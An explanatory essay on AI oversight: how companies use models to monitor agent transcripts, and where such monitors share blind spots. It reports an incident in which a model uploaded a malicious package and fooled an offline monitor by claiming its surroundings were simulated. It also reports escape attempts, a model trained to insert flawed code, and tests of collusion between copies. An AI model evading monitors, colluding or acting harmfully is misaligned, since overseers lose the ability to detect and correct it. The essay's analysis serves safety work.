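A university can't afford to have a second person watch every exam, but an AI company can have another model read every flagged transcript, as Anthropic did in its search for signs of internet access. The cost can be fairly small. Srikumar and Nguyen report that one set of Anthropic's classifiers used to add 23% to the computing cost of running a model. The extra cost fell to about 1% when the company began running a light check on everything and the expensive check only on whatever looked risky.

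An AI reviewer that starts afresh with each transcript isn't affected by the 4,000 false alarms it read before, which should remove most of the fatigue that affects people. But false flags still have to be discarded, and a company can deliberately make that filtering too aggressive. Anthropic's second-stage filter follows written instructions to dismiss common false flags, much as a lecturer learns to do after the tenth sneeze, and both may dismiss a real case that looks like the usual false one. Anthropic can at least test its filter with planted cases, as it did with the five transcripts.

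A reviewer that never tires can still make the same mistake as the monitor every time. Suppose a monitor misses 10 of every 100 violations, 7 because no copy of the model would recognise them and 3 by chance. A second reading of everything by the same model would catch nearly all of those 3, leaving about 7.1% of violations undetected, and ten readings would still leave 7%. Extra readings therefore catch most chance errors, the kind tired people tend to make, but none of the errors that come from the model's training.

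It is hard to tell how many incidents a search misses. Anthropic's largest search found all four known incidents, but a search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Those four had also shaped what the company was looking for, so finding them is weaker evidence that the search would detect others.

There is direct evidence of a shared blind spot. Anthropic tested its new offline monitors, which read an agent's reasoning, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They caught two but would have missed the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the incident as harmless. A person might have believed it too. Anthropic itself at first accepted that the models thought they were in a simulation, and later said it should not have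 made such strong claims about what they believed.

The radiologists also went along with a wrong suggestion, but here the suggestion came from the agent under suspicion. The remedy may be similar too. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the same incident without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So even the same model can act as a partly independent reviewer if it doesn't read the agent's account first. But the reasoning in that account often reveals bad intentions, so a company would want one reviewer that reads it and another that sees only what happened.

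Checks that look for different things can also catch what others miss. Anthropic's live monitors, which look for attempts to escape a test environment, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, including the one that fooled the offline monitor. Perhaps this is because an escape attempt is easier to recognise than a harmful intention. In another test, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code under certain conditions. The company's audit missed the problem, but its monitoring detected it. At OpenAI, the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from ordinary security tools that watched the network and the accounts, not from a model reading transcripts.

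Using a different model is a less certain remedy. OpenAI runs several monitors over each transcript, including older models. That probably helps, but models from one company share much of their training data and methods, and an older model may be worse at following what a newer one is doing. Anthropic says in its April update that models that rarely misbehave can help supervise others if their failures are independent, but it doesn't give a measurement of how independent they are.

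An AI monitor might also recognise misbehaviour and deliberately let it pass, which exam reviewers have little reason to do for a stranger. Anthropic ran small tests in which a misaligned model might be tempted to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. But the scenarios were probably not very realistic, and another Claude model did most of the grading.

People therefore still have to check the AI reviewers, though they don't need to read everything. Before Anthropic's April update, researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts from settings where Claude models served as graders or monitors. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on a model's score, and found few important misses and no sign of tampering. At 15 minutes each, they could have read 160 transcripts in 40 hours.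 If they drew 50 of those purely at random and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that the AI reviewers were missing a violation in fewer than about 6% of transcripts. That would rule out frequent failures but provide almost no evidence about the one-in-a-million violations that the companies worry about most.
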